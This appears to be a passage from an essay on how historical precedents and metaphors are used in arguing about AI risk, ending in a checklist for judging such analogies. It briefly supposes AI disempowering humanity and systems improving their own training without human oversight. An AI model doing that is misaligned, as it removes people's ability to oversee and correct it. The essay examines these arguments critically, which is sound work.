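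Vermeer's most useful comparison is between two episodes in genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Four decades later many scientists called for restraint in editing the genes of human embryos, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. Vermeer thinks the first pause held because a small community agreed on a narrow question of safety, whereas the later dispute involved ethics, larger commercial interests and many more people. Two episodes cannot prove that, but they involve the same field and similar appeals, so the comparison is much closer than one between genetic engineering and nuclear weapons.

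People may also choose an analogy without noticing. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons for AI, including a brain, a tool, an alien, a weapon and "the new electricity". He argues that these comparisons influence which technologies people develop, what researchers study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers frame those problems and how courts apply the law. In lawsuits over image generators, for example, artists called the systems sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work, which suggests infringement. Defenders compared a generator to an art inspector who measures every picture, which suggests that it copies nothing.

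People can draw false inferences from a metaphor, even though the metaphor itself, as Maas holds, cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. For example, whether an image generator stores copies of pictures is a question of fact.

### "But AI is different"

People who offer a reassuring precedent are likely to be told that AI is different. AgentMa (2026), in *But AI is Different*, argues that the case for catastrophic risk rests mostly on this reply, and that no evidence can refute it. If a sceptic points out that people have long controlled coerced populations, the answer is that slaves had human goals and limited power, and a superintelligence would have neither. If the sceptic says that shortages of computing power will slow an AI that tries to improve itself, the answer is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round them. For any precedent, the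 believer can imagine an AI so capable that the precedent would not apply. AgentMa thinks this explains why well-informed people with the same facts put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent.

The complaint is fair when the difference is vague. If "sufficiently intelligent" means intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle, the claim is true by definition and gives no information about the systems companies are building.

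The other half of AgentMa's case, that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor record of predicting the world, is weaker. The evidence is a passage by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on the Russian revolutionaries, who debated their future intensely and missed what turned out to matter. AgentMa chose this single case because the predictions failed. A critic could answer with the physicist Leó Szilárd, who foresaw atomic bombs years before anyone had built one and tried to keep the relevant research secret. Neither example shows how often abstract reasoning about new technology succeeds.

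A reader, Vivek S, replied that history is a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy but a poor guide to whether it will automate all intellectual work. Electricity and television did not, but he argued that there was never a clear way they could have, as there is for AI. For questions such as whether AI might disempower humanity, he saw no good alternative to conceptual argument and recommended humility about the results. His point about electricity matters most because he gives a specific reason to expect that the precedent will not apply to AI.

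A specific difference can also be open to evidence. AgentMa wrote in May 2026 that current systems showed no recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Makrehchi had proposed testing for this by checking whether systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. If a company showed that its models were doing a growing share of the research behind their successors, but people still supervised the work, the result would not meet Makrehchi's test. It should still change the view of someone who had relied on the absence of any self-improvement, and a shrinking share should change the view of the other side.

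The same standard applies to people who dismiss alarming precedents. Objecting that an AI is not a conquistador is no better than objecting that a superintelligence is not a slave, unless the objector can explain which difference matters.

### Questions to ask of any such argument

- **Is the claim that something is possible, that it is likely, or that a policy would work?** Allison said that his list of rivalries was not meant for statisticians, but he had also used it to say that war was more likely than not.
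- **How did the writer find the cases, and which ones ended differently?** Someone who cites Napoleon's defeat should also have something to say about Qin's victory.
- **Would another historian disagree about the fact that the argument needs?** In Kokotajlo's case that fact is whether Cortés really ruled Mexico before smallpox arrived.
- **What caused the outcome, and is that cause present now?** American firepower could hold a front line across Korea, and South Vietnam had no such line to hold.
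- **Has the writer listed differences for the analogies they like as well as those they dislike?** Ball and Bundy each did half of this.
- **Would the writer accept an equally good analogy that points the other way?** Anyone persuaded by the chimpanzee should be able to explain what is wrong with the golden retriever.
- **What evidence would change the writer's mind?** Alexander asked this about swine flu when the outbreak had killed one soldier, and a good answer would have named the number of cases outside Fort Dix that justified vaccinating the country.
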